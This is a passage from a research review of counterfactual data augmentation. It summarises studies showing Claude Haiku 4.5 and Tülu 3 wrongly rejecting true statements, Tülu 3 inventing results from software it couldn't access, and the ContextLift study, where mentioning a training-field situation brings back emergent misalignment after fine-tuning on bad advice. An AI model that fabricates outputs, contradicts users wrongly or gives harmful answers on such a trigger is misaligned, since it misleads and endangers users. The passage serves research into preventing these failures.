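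Developers also introduce shortcuts by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for misplaced behaviour in the leading models of late 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. On the search's final prompts, Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user 52% of the time, and the larger Opus 4.5 9% of the time. The search favours prompts that cause failures, so these aren't error rates in ordinary use.

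Murray and colleagues traced similar errors in Tülu 3, an open model, to its published training data. About 250 examples show how to reject questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises in the same format too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In one maths dataset, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and many of the answers called a piece of mathematical software. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions, Tülu 3 more often tried to call the software, which it couldn't access, and made up the results.

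For the invention questions, removing some of the rejections from the training data made wrong denials less common, and so did adding questions in the same format with true premises. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. The added questions serve the same purpose as CAD, because the format now appears with both kinds of answer. But they aren't edited copies of particular examples, and their effect wasn't compared with that of adding an equal amount of other data.

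### Counterfactual copies in a large model's training data

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) provides the most direct test, with a size-matched baseline. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Developers can mostly prevent this by mixing harmless requests with good answers into the training data. But the harmful answers return when the user mentions a situation from the training field before asking the question, such as looking after a company's servers.

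Mai and Kaczér argue that the situation has become a shortcut because it appears only with bad advice in the mixed data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar causal account, in which whoever assembles the data determines both the task and the persona behind the answers, so the two always occur together.

Mai and Kaczér break the link by copying opening sentences from random training prompts and attaching them to harmless requests, while keeping the good answers. Like the rewritten clinical notes, these edits change the misleading attribute and keep the label. But here nobody has to identify the attribute in advance, because a simple rule copies whatever comes before the user's first request.

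They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad advice and 1,080 harmless examples. In the counterfactual version, half of the harmless examples were copies of the other half with a sentence attached. These are the percentages of coherent answers that were misaligned when a broad question followed a sentence about the training field:

| Harmless examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
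| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half repeated unchanged | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Half repeated with everyday sentences | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half repeated with sentences from the training prompts | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

The copies help only when they include a sentence about a situation, so repetition alone can't explain the improvement. Sentences from everyday conversations gave about three quarters of the benefit, so the edits also help across topics. SNLI insertions transferred less well to other kinds of edit. But the test sentences had the same form as many of the copied ones, a short statement before a request, so the test still partly matches the training edits. Mai and Kaczér don't claim that the method covers other triggers, such as an unusual output format.

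The method also worked when only 600 of 6,000 training examples contained bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers was 2.0% to 4.1%, compared with 7.5% to 18.3% with ordinary harmless examples. But the method didn't stop the narrow behaviour. After training on the larger sets of bad advice, the model still gave misaligned answers to at least 92% of requests within the field. These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and another language model judged the answers.

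### What remains untested

Few studies have tested label-flipping CAD on large general-purpose models outside reward modelling. In reward modelling, He and colleagues found small gains over ordinary data, and almost none for the strongest model. Work on NLI still mostly uses small classifiers. Román Jaimes used ELECTRA-Small, and *UNMASK* (August 2026) retrained BERT and RoBERTa on balanced groups of examples, which raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points.

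No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a current large model on NLI data with revised examples, compared it with one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, and tested both on HANS and the negation test. Tu and colleagues' results suggest that the gain from revised examples would be small if the ordinary data already contains enough exceptions to the shortcut. The gain could be larger for a narrow dataset with almost no exceptions, like the bad-advice data.

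No study has directly tested CAD on the failures that remain in the strongest prompted models either. Training on edited copies of examples might help with altered riddles or coding tasks, where a familiar cue leads to the wrong answer. It is less likely to help a model that miscounts the mugs in a picture, unless the miscounting also comes from a misleading cue in its training data.
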